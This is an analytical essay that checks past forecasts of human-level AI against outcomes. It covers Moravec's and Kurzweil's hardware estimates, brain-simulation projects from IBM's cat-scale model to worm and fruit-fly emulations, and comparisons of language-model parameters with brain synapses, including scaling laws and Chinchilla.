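In his 1988 book, *Mind Children*, Moravec estimated that a humanlike machine would need ten trillion operations per second. If the trend continued, he wrote, a $10 million supercomputer would reach that speed before 2010, and a $1,000 personal computer would reach it by 2030. This implies that the price would halve every 18 months. One section is titled "Human equivalence in 40 years", which points to 2028. Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* says that Moravec predicted "strong AI" for about 2010, but that was his date for a powerful enough machine that hardly anybody could afford. The absence of human-level AI in 2010 therefore does not refute his forecast.

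Yudkowsky also puts the first machine with ten trillion operations per second in 2008, which is several years too late. In a postscript from October 1998, Bostrom reported that the US Department of Energy had ordered one from IBM for $85 million, to be delivered in 2000. *Robot Predictions Evolution*, which Moravec wrote in April 2004, mentions several supercomputers above that speed by the early 2000s, including a cluster of 1,100 Macintosh computers at Virginia Tech that cost about $6 million. That cluster met the speed and price in his 1988 forecast about six years early.

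Bostrom's predicted dates for the largest supercomputers were also good. He started from the fastest machine of December 1997, which ran at 1.5 × 10¹² operations per second, and assumed that speeds would double every 12 or 18 months.

| Forecast | Expected | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec in *Mind Children*: 10¹³ in a $10 million supercomputer | Before 2010 | About $6 million by 2004 |
| Bostrom: 10¹⁴ in the fastest supercomputer | 2004–2008 | IBM's Blue Gene/L at 2.6 × 10¹⁴ by October 2005 |
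| Bostrom: 10¹⁷ in the fastest supercomputer | 2015–2024 | The US machine Summit passed 10¹⁷ in 2018 |
| Moravec: 10¹⁴ for $1,000 | 2020s | Between 5 × 10¹³ and 10¹⁴ in 2025 |
| Kurzweil: 10¹⁶ for $1,000 | 2023 | At least 100 times too expensive in 2025 |

The last two outcomes depend on the price of graphics chips, which now do most AI computing. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a graphics card for home computers, launched in January 2025 at $1,999. It performs about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s on 32-bit numbers and about twice that on the 16-bit numbers common in AI. At that price, $1,000 buys about 5 × 10¹³ FLOP/s at 32 bits or 10¹⁴ at 16 bits, not counting the rest of the computer, so Moravec's forecast for cheap hardware was about right.

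Kurzweil's forecast was much too early because it assumed too high a growth rate. His formula gives 5 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second per $1,000 in 2025, at least 500 times what the card delivers. Starting from 10¹⁴ in 2025 and doubling every 18 months, a $1,000 machine would reach his figure of 10¹⁶ in about 2035.

Without graphics chips, Moravec's forecast for the 2020s would look too early. He was counting instructions on general-purpose computers, whereas a graphics card reaches its full speed only on work that divides into thousands of similar pieces. In 1992 he had tried a machine of that kind, a Connection Machine with 4,096 small processors, and never got more than about 40 MIPS out of it, while his desktop computer already managed 20. In the 1998 exchange, the systems architect Dan Clemmensen suggested that specialised chips might bring human-level hardware sooner. Moravec agreed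 that they helped with modems and graphics but thought the advantage might be fleeting.

When the supercomputer Blue Gene/L passed 10¹⁴ operations per second in 2005, Bostrom wrote that no dramatic breakthrough in general AI seemed to have occurred. He had earlier made "a wild guess" that neuroscientists would know enough about the brain's basic principles by about 2012. In 2008 he put the probability of superintelligence by 2033 below 50%. Language models passed Turing's test 20 years after Blue Gene/L reached 10¹⁴, and passing that test requires much less than human-level AI. If 10¹⁴ operations per second was enough for human-level AI, something else was missing for at least two decades.

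### What a speed leaves out

Some of the delay came from shrinking budgets. By Moravec's estimate, general computing power grew 100,000-fold between 1960 and 1990, but the power available to AI programs stayed at about 1 MIPS because AI budgets shrank as fast as computers became cheaper. In *Power and Presence* (1998), he describes researchers moving from $10 million supercomputers in the mid-1960s to $10,000 workstations in the late 1980s. After 1990, the researchers' computing power began to double every year, and programs that could read text, recognise speech and drive cars soon followed. He took this as evidence that computing power sets the pace of AI.

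The economist Robin Hanson thought the examples of chess, vision, speech and handwriting were one-sided, because many AI researchers had avoided those fields when they saw how much computing the work would need. They had instead chosen problems that seemed to depend on how much a program knows, and he saw no particular reason to expect faster machines to solve those. He also asked why, if computing power determined the rate of progress, nobody fired most of the researchers and bought supercomputers for the rest.

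Moravec answered with a small model in which a thousand researchers each have a 100-MIPS computer and the cost of computing halves every year. Their computers reach 100 million MIPS, and the researchers reach full AI, in year 20. If the funders keep only 125 researchers and give each one eight times the computing, the hardware is ready in year 17. With ten researchers and a supercomputer for each, it is ready in year 14, but Moravec did not believe that ten people could do enough trial and error by then. Hanson replied that the model therefore needed to include the number of trials, the cost of each one, and how the rate of successful trials depends on people and machines, none of which are part of a forecast in operations per second.

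Learning is the largest omission, because a system has to run for some time before it learns anything, and Moravec's R does not include that time. A brain at 10¹⁴ operations per second performs about 10²³ operations in its first 30 years. A $1,000 computer of the same speed would also need 30 years to learn as much, even if it learned as efficiently as a child and its designers got everything right on the first attempt.

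Moravec was aware of part of this problem. He expected manufacturers to train robots on factory supercomputers with perhaps 1,000 times the power of the robot's own computer, then copy the results into every machine they sold. A computer 1,000 times as fast as a brain does 30 years of the brain's computing in 11 days. His description roughly fits how companies now train a model once and run many copies, but he never added the factory's computing to his estimate of what human-level AI needs.

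Llama 3.1 405B, one of the models that passed the Turing test, needs about 8 × 10¹² FLOP/s to write ten tokens a second, slightly less than Moravec's 1988 estimate for the brain. But Meta used about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train it, some 400 times what a brain computes in 30 years by his later estimate. A computer running at 10¹⁴ FLOP/s would need about 12,000 years to do that training.

The training text came to about 15 trillion pieces of words. Moravec knew that learning programs needed examples, and his 1998 paper describes how Carnegie Mellon University trained a speech recogniser, Sphinx II, on hundreds of hours of recordings from thousands of volunteers. But he didn't treat a shortage of examples as a possible cause of delay. Bostrom worried more about learning methods. He thought backpropagation, the standard way to train neural networks, worked well only up to a few thousand neurons.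 Companies now use it to train the largest models, so he was too pessimistic about backpropagation, but he was right that a fast enough computer would be no use without a learning method that worked at that scale.

Operations per second also leaves out memory. Moravec estimated the brain's memory separately, at one byte for each of its 100 trillion synapses, or 100 million megabytes. Computers had long had about one megabyte per MIPS, and his two brain estimates happened to have the same ratio, which he took as a sign that both were about right. Bostrom concluded from similar figures that forecasters could concentrate on speed. The ratio has not lasted. The RTX 5090 matches Moravec's estimate of the brain's operations per second but has 32 gigabytes of memory, about 3,000 times less than his memory estimate.

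### Kurzweil's 2029 date

*Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) reports that Kurzweil has often given 2029 as the year by which an AI will match people at everything they can do. By late 2026 AI systems could do much expert mental work, so this date looks far more plausible than it did when he first gave it. His description of such an AI in Scientific American also includes human emotions and physical movement, where robots still fall far short of people.

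Kurzweil's figure of 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second led him to predict that $1,000 would buy the computing power of a brain by about 2020. He called processing power necessary but not sufficient, and allowed until 2029 for people to master the software. In Edge's *The Singularity*, he conceded that the software was the more controversial part of his forecast. No calculation comparable to the one for hardware supports the extra nine years, so even if 2029 turns out to be exactly right, it would lend little support to the hardware figure.

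He also expected the average personal computer to equal 1,000 brains in 2029, which by his figures is 2 × 10¹⁹ calculations per second. In 2025, $1,000 bought 10¹⁴, so computing would have to become about 200,000 times cheaper in four years to meet his forecast. If performance per dollar doubles every 18 months, that will take 26 years. Even if human-level AI arrives in 2029, personal computers will be about five orders of magnitude slower than he expected.

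The software also developed differently from what Kurzweil expected. He listed neural networks among the possible methods, but he expected engineers to eventually succeed by copying the brain, after scanning frozen slices of it or sending microscopic robots through its blood vessels. Developers of language models instead trained large networks on text, without a detailed map of any human brain.

A correct date would still be some evidence for his and Moravec's broader view that AI would arrive once computing was cheap enough. The price of an operation is relevant to forecasts because it determines how much training a company can afford. But both men based their dates on when a $1,000 machine would match the speed of one brain. Moravec thought it would make no economic sense to tie up a $20 million supercomputer to produce one artificial human when millions of real ones were available. Yet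 he had explained earlier in the same paper how one expensive training run could supply any number of copies. The relevant budget was therefore that of a company with millions of customers. Such a company could afford human-level training long before or long after a household could afford a human-level computer, depending on how much training was needed.

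## Brain simulations counted in neurons and synapses, 2005–2026

Kurzweil converted the brain's synapses into a processing speed, while other researchers used neurons and synapses themselves as the unit. They ran simulations on supercomputers, reported the number of neurons and synapses simulated as a share of some animal's brain, and forecast when a simulation would reach human size. Anatomists can count cells, but synapse counts are rougher. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) puts the human total between 100 trillion and 1,000 trillion synapses.

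### IBM's cat-scale simulation

Dharmendra Modha's group at IBM simulated the cortex of progressively larger mammals. Modha (2009) lists four models, the last of which won the Gordon Bell Prize for supercomputing.

| Scale of the model | Date | Neurons | Synapses | Slower than real time by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% of a mouse cortex | December 2006 | 8 million | 50 billion | 10 times |
| Rat cortex | April 2007 | 56 million | 448 billion | 10 times |
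| 1% of a human cortex | March 2009 | 200 million | 2 trillion | 100 to 1,000 times |
| Cat cortex | November 2009 | 1.6 billion | 8.6 trillion | About 100 to 1,000 times |

Each simulated neuron was a single point that added up its inputs and fired when the total was large enough. The synapses could grow stronger or weaker. Nobody had mapped a cat's cortex connection by connection, so the wiring followed statistics from anatomical studies. When the researchers stimulated the model, activity spread through it much as it does in real brains, and in some runs it alternated between active and quiet periods, as in sleep. Modha cautioned that the cat-scale simulation "does not chase the rat", and that neuroscientists did not yet have a recipe for wiring up a cognitive system.

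He did forecast a human-scale version. The cat-scale model was 4.5% of the size of the human cortex and ran 83 times slower than real time on a computer capable of 5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. Scaling up for both size and speed gives

5 × 10¹⁴ × 83 / 0.045 ≈ 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s

Modha estimated the requirement at a little over 10¹⁸ operations per second and, based on the trend in supercomputers, expected a machine that fast in 2019. Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, was the first to reach 10¹⁸, in 2022, so the hardware forecast was only three years too early.

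The simulation followed soon afterwards. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a model called the Digital Twin Brain, which has all 86 billion neurons of a human brain but only 47.8 trillion synapses. It ran 65 to 119 times slower than real time on about 14,000 graphics processors. Its builders tuned it to reproduce brain scans of people looking at pictures, and its simulated signals correlated at 0.75 with the real ones across the cortex. That is a respectable fit, but the model is still far from human thought, so a simulation can have as many neurons as a person without having a person's abilities.

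Henry Markram, a neuroscientist in Lausanne who ran a rival simulation called Blue Brain, objected to the cat comparison within days. Futurismic's *IBM cat-brain sim actually a scam?* (2009) quotes his open letter to IBM's chief technology officer, in which he called the announcement a scam. Real neurons combine signals along their long branches, and pores called ion channels control when they fire. IBM's point neurons had no branches and no detailed ion channels, and Markram said they left out 99.999% of the brain.

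That percentage was rhetoric, but he was right that a neuron count does not show how detailed each simulated neuron is. Some press coverage also went beyond IBM's claims. Scientific American's *IBM Simulates 4.5 percent of the Human Brain* reported that the group had completely simulated a cat's brain, but the model covered only the cortex and the thalamus, which relays signals to it. The 4.5% referred only to the human cortex. Most human neurons are in the cerebellum, so 1.6 billion neurons is less than 2% of the whole brain's total.

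### Markram's ten years

In Boston University's *Mind over matter*, Markram says that Blue Brain "is probably going to outlive all of us". By 2009 he had changed his mind and, in a lecture described in Scientific American's *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations*, promised a computer simulation of a human brain within ten years.

Blue Brain's largest recent model, from 2024, covers 36 cubic millimetres of rat cortex, with 4.2 million neurons and 14.2 billion synapses. A human brain has about 20,000 times as many neurons, and even IBM's rat-scale model of 2007 had 13 times as many. Markram's team had used its computing power for detail, giving each neuron branches and ion channels. The team had no map of the wiring, so it placed computer-generated neurons in a virtual block of tissue, connected them where their branches passed close together, and removed connections until the density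 matched real cortex. The model's response to a simulated whisker movement resembled recordings from live animals. But the neuroscientist Yves Frégnac pointed out that its wiring is only statistically realistic. Different settings for the neurons and synapses can produce similar activity, so a good match does not prove that the settings are right.

The European Union took up Markram's larger goal in 2013 with the Human Brain Project, which he helped to found. He lost control of it in 2015, after hundreds of neuroscientists protested against its direction and management. The project ended in 2023, after costing roughly €600 million. It had produced brain atlases, shared computing services and brain-inspired computers, but no simulated human brain, so Markram's date was too early by a margin that is still unknown.

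### The same neurons at different levels of detail

In *Whole Brain Emulation*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) worked out how much the chosen level of detail matters. They define an emulation as a model that reproduces the causal processes inside a brain as well as its outward behaviour. Building one would require both a scan of all the brain's parts and the rules for how each part changes from moment to moment.

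Sandberg and Bostrom list eleven levels of detail, from broad functional modules down to quantum interactions. Where they can, they estimate the computing requirement by multiplying the number of things to track by the operations per update and the updates per second. At level 5, electrophysiology, a model follows the voltages and currents in 10¹⁵ small compartments of neurons:

10¹⁵ compartments × 10³ operations × 10⁴ updates per second = 10²² FLOP/s

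They then estimate when $1 million will buy that speed. One set of dates is based on computing per dollar growing tenfold every 3.7 years, as it had for supercomputers, and the other on tenfold growth every 6.4 years, the pace for ordinary computers.

| Level | What the model tracks | FLOP/s | Year, supercomputer trend | Year, ordinary-computer trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ | 2008 | 2023 |
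| 4 | Individual neurons firing | 10¹⁸ | 2019 | 2042 |
| 5 | Voltages and currents within each neuron | 10²² | 2033 | 2068 |
| 6 | Concentrations of small molecules as well | 10²⁵ | 2044 | 2087 |
| 7 | Proteins and gene activity as well | 10²⁶ | 2048 | 2093 |
| 9 | Where protein complexes sit in the cell | 10³⁰ | 2063 | 2119 |
| 10 | Single molecules | 10⁴³ | 2111 | 2201 |

(The inputs for level 4 actually multiply to 10¹⁹, which would delay its dates by four to six years.)

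From level 4 down, every row describes the same 100 billion or so neurons, but the computing required rises by 25 orders of magnitude. IBM was working at about level 4, and its own forecast of 10¹⁸ FLOP/s in 2019 matches that row exactly. Markram wanted level 5, which needs 10,000 times as much computing and would be available 14 or 26 years later. Most experts at a 2007 workshop in Oxford expected the required level to be between 4 and 6, a range that spans seven orders of magnitude in computing, or 25 to 45 years. Two of the experts thought the first emulations might need some elements from level 8 or 9.

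Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that human emulation should be possible before mid-century if level 5 is enough. With a budget of $1 million, only the supercomputer trend supports this, because the slower trend gives a date of 2068. With $1 billion, the slower trend gives 2049, so both trends support the conclusion.

At 2025 graphics card prices, $1 million buys between 5 × 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. The ordinary-computer trend implied about 2 × 10¹⁵ for that year and the supercomputer trend about 4 × 10¹⁹, so the first grew too slowly and the second much too fast. If the speed $1 million buys doubles every 18 months from 2025, it will be enough for level 4 in the early 2030s and for level 5 around 2050.

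Memory may be a bigger hardware limit than speed by then. A single graphics processor from 2025 is fast enough to simulate a mouse brain made of simple neurons, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, but the model would need 1 to 2 terabytes of memory and the processor has 0.288 terabytes.

### A worm with 302 neurons

All these dates assume that somebody has a suitable scan and can turn it into a working model. Small animals test that assumption well because simulating their brains takes so little computing. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons. Biologists published its wiring diagram in 1986, after about 15 years of work. It included some 5,000 chemical synapses, 2,000 connections to muscles and 600 gap junctions, which are direct electrical links between cells. An ordinary home computer can run a model of that size.

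OpenWorm, an open project that began in 2011, produced a simulated worm that crawls. Its neurons drove the body but received no signals back from it. In 2024 the Chinese project BAAIWorm added that feedback. Its simulated worm moves in a realistic zigzag towards an attractive chemical, but has only 136 of the real worm's neurons. Real worms also learn which smells signal food or harm, search for food in stages and sleep. Nearly 40 years after the wiring diagram was published, no simulation had reproduced all of these behaviours.

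The worm's wiring diagram shows which neurons connect but not how strongly they affect each other, because electron microscopes reveal a synapse's shape but little of its chemistry. In 2023 Randi and colleagues activated worm neurons with light and recorded how others responded, covering 23,433 pairs. Signals often travelled differently than expected from the anatomy, because neurons also release chemicals that reach cells they have no synapse with. The worm's genes encode more than 300 neuropeptides, one type of these chemicals, and no worm simulation had included them by 2025. Two worms of the same age and sex can also differ in 40 to 50% of their connections.

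Modellers also lack much of the data on how each cell behaves. Two neurons with identical connections can respond differently to the same input if they have different ion channels. Most worm neurons seem to raise and lower their voltage smoothly rather than fire. Modellers have to learn these properties from living cells, and researchers have made the necessary electrical recordings for only a small subset of the worm's ion channels.

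A wiring diagram also shows a dead animal's brain at a single moment. Animals learn partly by changing their synapses, so a model that learns needs rules for those changes. A single scan does not reveal those rules, and neither does simulating more neurons.

### What the fruit fly's wiring can predict

The fruit fly is better evidence for the value of wiring diagrams. In 2024 a research consortium published one for the whole brain of an adult female, with 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. Philip Shiu, who later co-wrote the 2025 report, used it with colleagues to simulate over 127,000 of the neurons. They had no measurements of individual synapses, so they gave every synapse the same strength, chosen so that sugar-sensing neurons drove a mouthpart neuron at a realistic rate. They inferred whether each neuron excites or inhibits its neighbours from the chemical it releases.

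The team then compared 164 predictions about feeding and grooming with experiments, and 91% were correct, even though the model had only one adjustable number and no gap junctions. This suggests that wiring explains much of what simple circuits do, at least over short periods.

In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems connected a simulated fly brain to a simulated body, which walked and groomed itself. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) gives the simulation's "behavior accuracy" as 91%, but that figure appears to be Shiu's score for neural circuits, which he tested without a body. The simulated fly cannot form memories because the model has no rules for changing its synapses.

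Lifelike movement is weak evidence that a model works like the animal. *The digital sphinx* (Tuthill, 2026) describes a deliberately absurd test in which Tuthill and his colleagues connected the worm's wiring diagram to a simulated fly's body. They trained an artificial neural network to translate the worm's motor signals into leg movements, and because of that training the simulated body walked very much like a fly.

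Similar doubts apply to the virtual flies that spread online in September 2026, after researchers released a map of a male fly's entire central nervous system. One appeared to play the video game Beat Saber. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) explains that the fly's creator had overtrained it on a single track and that it made little use of its visual input.

Recordings from living flies provide a stricter test. *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动* (许, 2026) describes a model that links the wiring diagram to each of the fly's 96 leg muscles and to thousands of bristles and other sensors. When the researchers prompted the model to turn, the neurons running down from its brain were active in a similar way to those in real flies making the same movement. But this model, too, relies on machine learning to fill in what the diagram leaves out.

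### Forecasts with conditions attached

None of this arguably refutes Sandberg and Bostrom. Their table gives the earliest year in which the computing would be affordable, and they list scanning and interpreting the scan as separate requirements. They also warned that these would be harder to forecast, because a mass market pays for faster computers while only a few researchers work on scanning whole brains. The field has stayed small. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation.

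The fruit fly supports this defence. In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom judged that existing computers could already simulate a fly's brain, but researchers did not have a complete wiring diagram of one until 2024. Shiu's model followed within the year, so the lack of a scan had held them back.

A complete map of a human brain is still far off. The cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the worm to about $100 for a young zebrafish, but at $100 per neuron, mapping a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. The largest complete brain map grew from 302 neurons to 139,255 in 38 years, doubling every 4.3 years. At that pace, a complete human map would arrive in about 2107, more than half a century after $1 million buys enough computing for level 5. This trend is unreliable because it rests on two data points, and a few cheaper methods could bring the date forward by decades. Even so,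 the forecasters predicted dates for computing power, which was growing much faster than the supply of brain maps.

The failure to emulate the worm is harder to explain away, because its wiring diagram has existed since 1986 and computing has not been the obstacle for decades. A defender of the forecast can correctly answer that nobody has paid for the thousands of hours of experiments needed to measure how every neuron responds, but this makes the forecast depend on measurements of living brains as well as scans of dead ones. For a mouse, Zanichelli and colleagues see no foreseeable technology that could record every neuron at once. Emulating larger brains would therefore depend on working out what cells do from their structure and chemistry. Sandberg and Bostrom listed this as an open question in 2008, and it remains one.

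The defence is weakest for Markram, who named a ten-year deadline before the European Union spent hundreds of millions of euros on a project he helped found. The money could not make up for the missing data, and by 2025 the largest piece of human brain scanned in enough detail to see synapses was about one cubic millimetre. Researchers had fully checked the tracing of 104 of its neurons.

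## Parameters compared with synapses, 2018–2026

Researchers who simulated brains counted synapses because they were modelling real ones. Around 2020, forecasters began comparing the brain's synapses with the parameters of language models, which nobody had designed to copy a brain. Most of a neural network's parameters are weights, which set how strongly one artificial neuron's output affects the next. The strength of a synapse does much the same between real neurons, and both weights and synapses change with learning. Counting one parameter as one synapse gives an anchor of at least 10¹⁴ parameters.

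Language models had far fewer than 100 trillion parameters, but they were growing fast. OpenAI's GPT-1 had 117 million parameters in 2018 and GPT-3 had 175 billion in 2020 (Erdil, 2024, *Frontier language models have become much smaller*). If that 1,500-fold growth had continued at the same pace, a model would have reached 100 trillion by early 2022.

### How size became the headline number

Size also seemed to predict performance. For *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and measured each one's loss, a score for how badly it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word). With plenty of data and training time, the loss L depended on the number of parameters N:

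L = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

Each doubling of N therefore lowers the loss by about 5%. The constant happens to be close to the number of synapses in a brain, but Kaplan and colleagues pointed out that it depends on how the text is split into tokens and has no fundamental meaning.

They also worked out how to divide a fixed compute budget between a larger model and more text. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, and calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more, so

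training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) reported that the best model size for a given amount of compute grew in proportion to compute raised to the power 0.73, and the best amount of text to the power 0.27. A company with ten times the compute should therefore make its model about 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times as much text. Larger models learned more from each token, so the way to reach a given loss with the least compute was to train a very large model and stop early.

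Loss falls more slowly with extra parameters than with extra data, so a model needs more parameters to keep a shortage of them from becoming the main source of loss. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this can look backwards.

Companies followed this advice closely. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) puts GPT-3 at about 1.7 training tokens per parameter and Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM at 1.44. Five of the largest models of the period ranged from 137 billion to 530 billion parameters, yet all were trained on 168 billion to 300 billion tokens. The amount of text varied so little that people could easily treat parameter count as a measure of how advanced a model was.

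### Finnveden's extrapolation

OpenAI's GPT-3 paper gave benchmark scores for eight models of different sizes. In *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, Finnveden (2020) explained why the obvious forecast, plotting the scores against size and extending the line, would understate the benefit of size. All eight models had trained on 300 billion tokens, far more than the small ones needed and barely enough for the largest, so the small models looked better than they should have. He instead plotted scores against loss, then used the formulas from Kaplan and colleagues to estimate the parameters, data and compute needed for each level of loss.

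Finnveden added the brain's synapse count, about 2 × 10¹⁴, to his graph and called synapses "approximately analogous" to parameters. His curves approached the maximum scores near the median size in Cotra's forecast, about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, and he took this as some evidence that her median was roughly right. This is weak evidence because her 80% range ran from 3 × 10¹¹ to 10¹⁸ parameters. He also thought a model that could solve all the benchmarks would probably still be much worse than people at many important tasks.

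He estimated that near-maximum scores would take at least three orders of magnitude more compute, costing about $1 billion. He thought five or six orders of magnitude would more likely than not be enough. That would have cost $100 billion to $1 trillion at 2020 prices, but he expected better software and cheaper hardware to reduce this to $1 billion to $10 billion within five to ten years. He thought such a model could easily automate many customer-service, personal-assistant and research-assistant tasks, but probably not most of the economy.

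New models' scores stayed close to the benchmark trend at first. In *PaLM in "Extrapolating GPT-N performance"*, Finnveden (2022) added PaLM's results and found its average score right on the trend, though some categories were above it and others below. He noted that two years of better methods should have put PaLM above the trend. GPT-4's scores in 2023 were also close to the trend on the few benchmarks that OpenAI reported. These results didn't test the comparison with synapses, because Finnveden's curves used loss and would have been the same if the brain had a tenth as many synapses.

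### The prediction about GPT-4

In August 2021 the chip company Cerebras announced a system that could run models with 120 trillion parameters. The largest models then had about a trillion. Tom's Hardware's *World's Largest Chip Unlocks Brain-Sized AI Models With Cerebras CS-2* compared the new figure with the brain's 100 trillion synapses. The company's chief executive, Andrew Feldman, spoke of "brain-scale neural networks" and, in a statement quoted by Future Timeline (2021), said that for language models "insights scale directly with parameters".

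Feldman also told Wired, "From talking to OpenAI, GPT-4 will be about 100 trillion parameters," and said it would not be ready for several years. He had a commercial interest in very large models, since he was selling the hardware to run them. The article, *A New Chip Cluster Will Make Massive AI Models Possible* by Knight (2021), also quotes OpenAI's Sam Altman, an investor in Cerebras. Asked whether a GPT model 100 times larger would necessarily be smarter, Altman said it was hard to be sure but that he was optimistic.

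No model with 120 trillion parameters existed, and Cerebras had tested its system with what Feldman called "synthetic parameters". The 120 trillion figure is a measure of memory capacity, much like Turing's 10⁹ bits, and parameters are useless until training has set their values.

The prediction spread widely anyway. One writer, who later apologised in The Algorithmic Bridge's *GPT-4*, repeated it in September 2021 in an article that drew 100,000 views. Altman denied the figure in an online question session soon after the article appeared, but after ChatGPT came out in late 2022, two images comparing the sizes of GPT-3 and GPT-4 drew five million views on Twitter. Tech Monitor wrote that a model on this scale would point towards the first artificial general intelligence. Futurism reported that Altman called the claim "complete bullshit" in January 2023.

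GPT-4 came out two months later. According to The Decoder, OpenAI kept the model's size secret, although it had published the sizes of its earlier models. The Decoder cites a report of one trillion parameters, and Erdil gives 1.8 trillion. By these estimates, Feldman's figure was between 56 and 100 times too high. By Erdil's figure, GPT-4 was about ten times the size of GPT-3, which had come out nearly three years earlier. That is growth of 2.3× a year, compared with almost 40× a year from GPT-1 to GPT-3. Even so, GPT-4 was much more capable than GPT-3.

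### Chinchilla and the cost of too little text

By then DeepMind had shown that developers had been scaling language models inefficiently. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on between 5 billion and 500 billion tokens. They analysed the results in three ways, and each time found that model size and the amount of training text should grow at about the same rate. With ten times the compute, a developer should train a model about three times as large on about three times as much text.

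Hoffmann and colleagues traced part of their disagreement with Kaplan and colleagues to the learning rate, which controls how far each training step changes the parameters. Developers lower it gradually during training, and results are best if it reaches its minimum just as the text runs out. Kaplan and colleagues had used one schedule for all their runs and read off the loss at points along the way, which made short runs look worse than they would have with a schedule of the right length. They therefore underestimated the best model size for small compute budgets and overestimated the best amount of text, which made the best size seem to rise more steeply with budget than it does. Many of their models also had fewer than 100 million parameters, and the trend bends slightly at larger sizes.

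Hoffmann and colleagues then tested the new rule with a model called Chinchilla, using the same compute budget as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher.

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Tokens per parameter | 1.1 | 20 |
| 6 × parameters × tokens | 5.0 × 10²³ FLOP | 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP |
| MMLU: exam questions in 57 subjects | 60.0% | 67.6% |
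| BIG-bench: 62 varied tasks | 54.4% | 65.1% |
| RACE-h: reading comprehension | 71.6% | 82.3% |
| Natural Questions: factual recall, after five examples | 24.5% | 31.5% |

(The formula is approximate, which is why it gives slightly different totals for two runs with the same budget.)

Chinchilla had a quarter of Gopher's parameters but did better on nearly every test. It also beat, more than a year early, the 63.4% that professional forecasters had expected the best model to score on MMLU in June 2023. The comparison with Gopher is imperfect because Chinchilla used a better training algorithm and a slightly different mix of text, and DeepMind could afford only one pair of runs at this scale. But the changes in algorithm and text are small compared with a fourfold cut in size.

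Hoffmann and colleagues also fitted a formula that separates the loss from having too few parameters from the loss from having too little text. With N for parameters and D for training tokens, it is

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

For Gopher, the parameter term is 0.05 and the text term is 0.25, so most of its avoidable loss came from a shortage of text. Chinchilla's terms are 0.08 and 0.16. A model with 100 trillion parameters, trained on Gopher's 300 billion tokens, would have a total loss of 1.95, compared with 1.94 for Chinchilla. It would have 1,400 times as many parameters as Chinchilla and would take 300 times as much compute to train, but would predict text about equally well. Nobody has tested the formula anywhere near that size, but it shows that a parameter count can be a poor guide to performance when the amount of training text is unknown.

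### What a brain-sized model would need

The new rule greatly increased the compute needed to train a brain-sized model well. Under the 2020 rule, scaling up from GPT-3 to 100 trillion parameters would take about 3 trillion tokens and 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that a model with 10 trillion parameters would need 216 trillion tokens and 1.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Because their rule increases tokens in proportion to parameters, a model with 100 trillion parameters would need about 2,200 trillion tokens and 1.3 × 10³⁰ FLOP, roughly 700 times the compute required under the 2020 rule.

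Training Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2024. If the compute in the largest training runs grows from there by 3.75× a year, the product of Genewein and colleagues' rates for hardware and spending, it will be enough under the old rule in 2027 and under the new one in 2032. There may never be enough text, however. Finnveden put the main public collection of web pages at a little over a trillion tokens and guessed that the web might hold 10 to 100 times as much, but even the top of that range is about 20 times too small.

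The correction should have led forecasters who extrapolated benchmark scores to predict earlier dates, because companies could now get more from the same compute. *Algorithmic progress in language models* estimates that the switch to the new rule cut the compute needed for a given loss by a factor of 1.75 for models the size of GPT-2 and by a factor of four for models the size of PaLM. Forecasters who were waiting for a compute-optimal model with as many parameters as the brain has synapses should instead have predicted a later date. In the comments on his 2022 post, Finnveden reran his copy of Cotra's brain-based calculation with the new rule and found that the median compute requirement rose by about 2.5 orders of magnitude.

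Another commenter estimated from the graphs that benchmark forecasts would need two orders of magnitude less compute, which would leave the two methods more than four orders apart. Finnveden thought this reduction was too large, because his own extrapolation already assumed that the amount of text would have to grow faster than Kaplan and colleagues advised. But he agreed about the direction in which each forecast would move. The same discovery reduced the compute needed to improve AI and pushed back the date of a forecast based on synapses, which is a good reason to doubt that the forecast was measuring capability.

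The brain does not follow either rule. A person lives through about a billion seconds in 30 years. At Finnveden's estimate of a quarter of a second per token, that is four billion tokens, or one for every 25,000 synapses. Chinchilla was trained on 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio 500,000 times higher. People also learn from sight, sound and touch, so the real gap is smaller, but closing it would take a great deal of extra information per second. A synapse and a parameter may do similar jobs, but brains and language models reach their abilities with very different ratios of experience to size.

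### Total and active parameters

Nearly all the models described so far are dense, meaning they use every parameter for every token. A mixture-of-experts model divides parts of its network into many smaller networks, called experts, and a component called a router picks a few of them for each token. The total parameter count of such a model includes all the experts, while the active count includes only the parameters used for a given token.

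The French company Mistral's Large 4 model has one trillion parameters, but only 49 billion are active, according to *Mistral debuts Large 4 'Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026). It needs memory for all one trillion, but its arithmetic per token is that of a dense model smaller than Chinchilla. The formula for training compute should therefore use the active count, because the total would make the estimate about 20 times too high.

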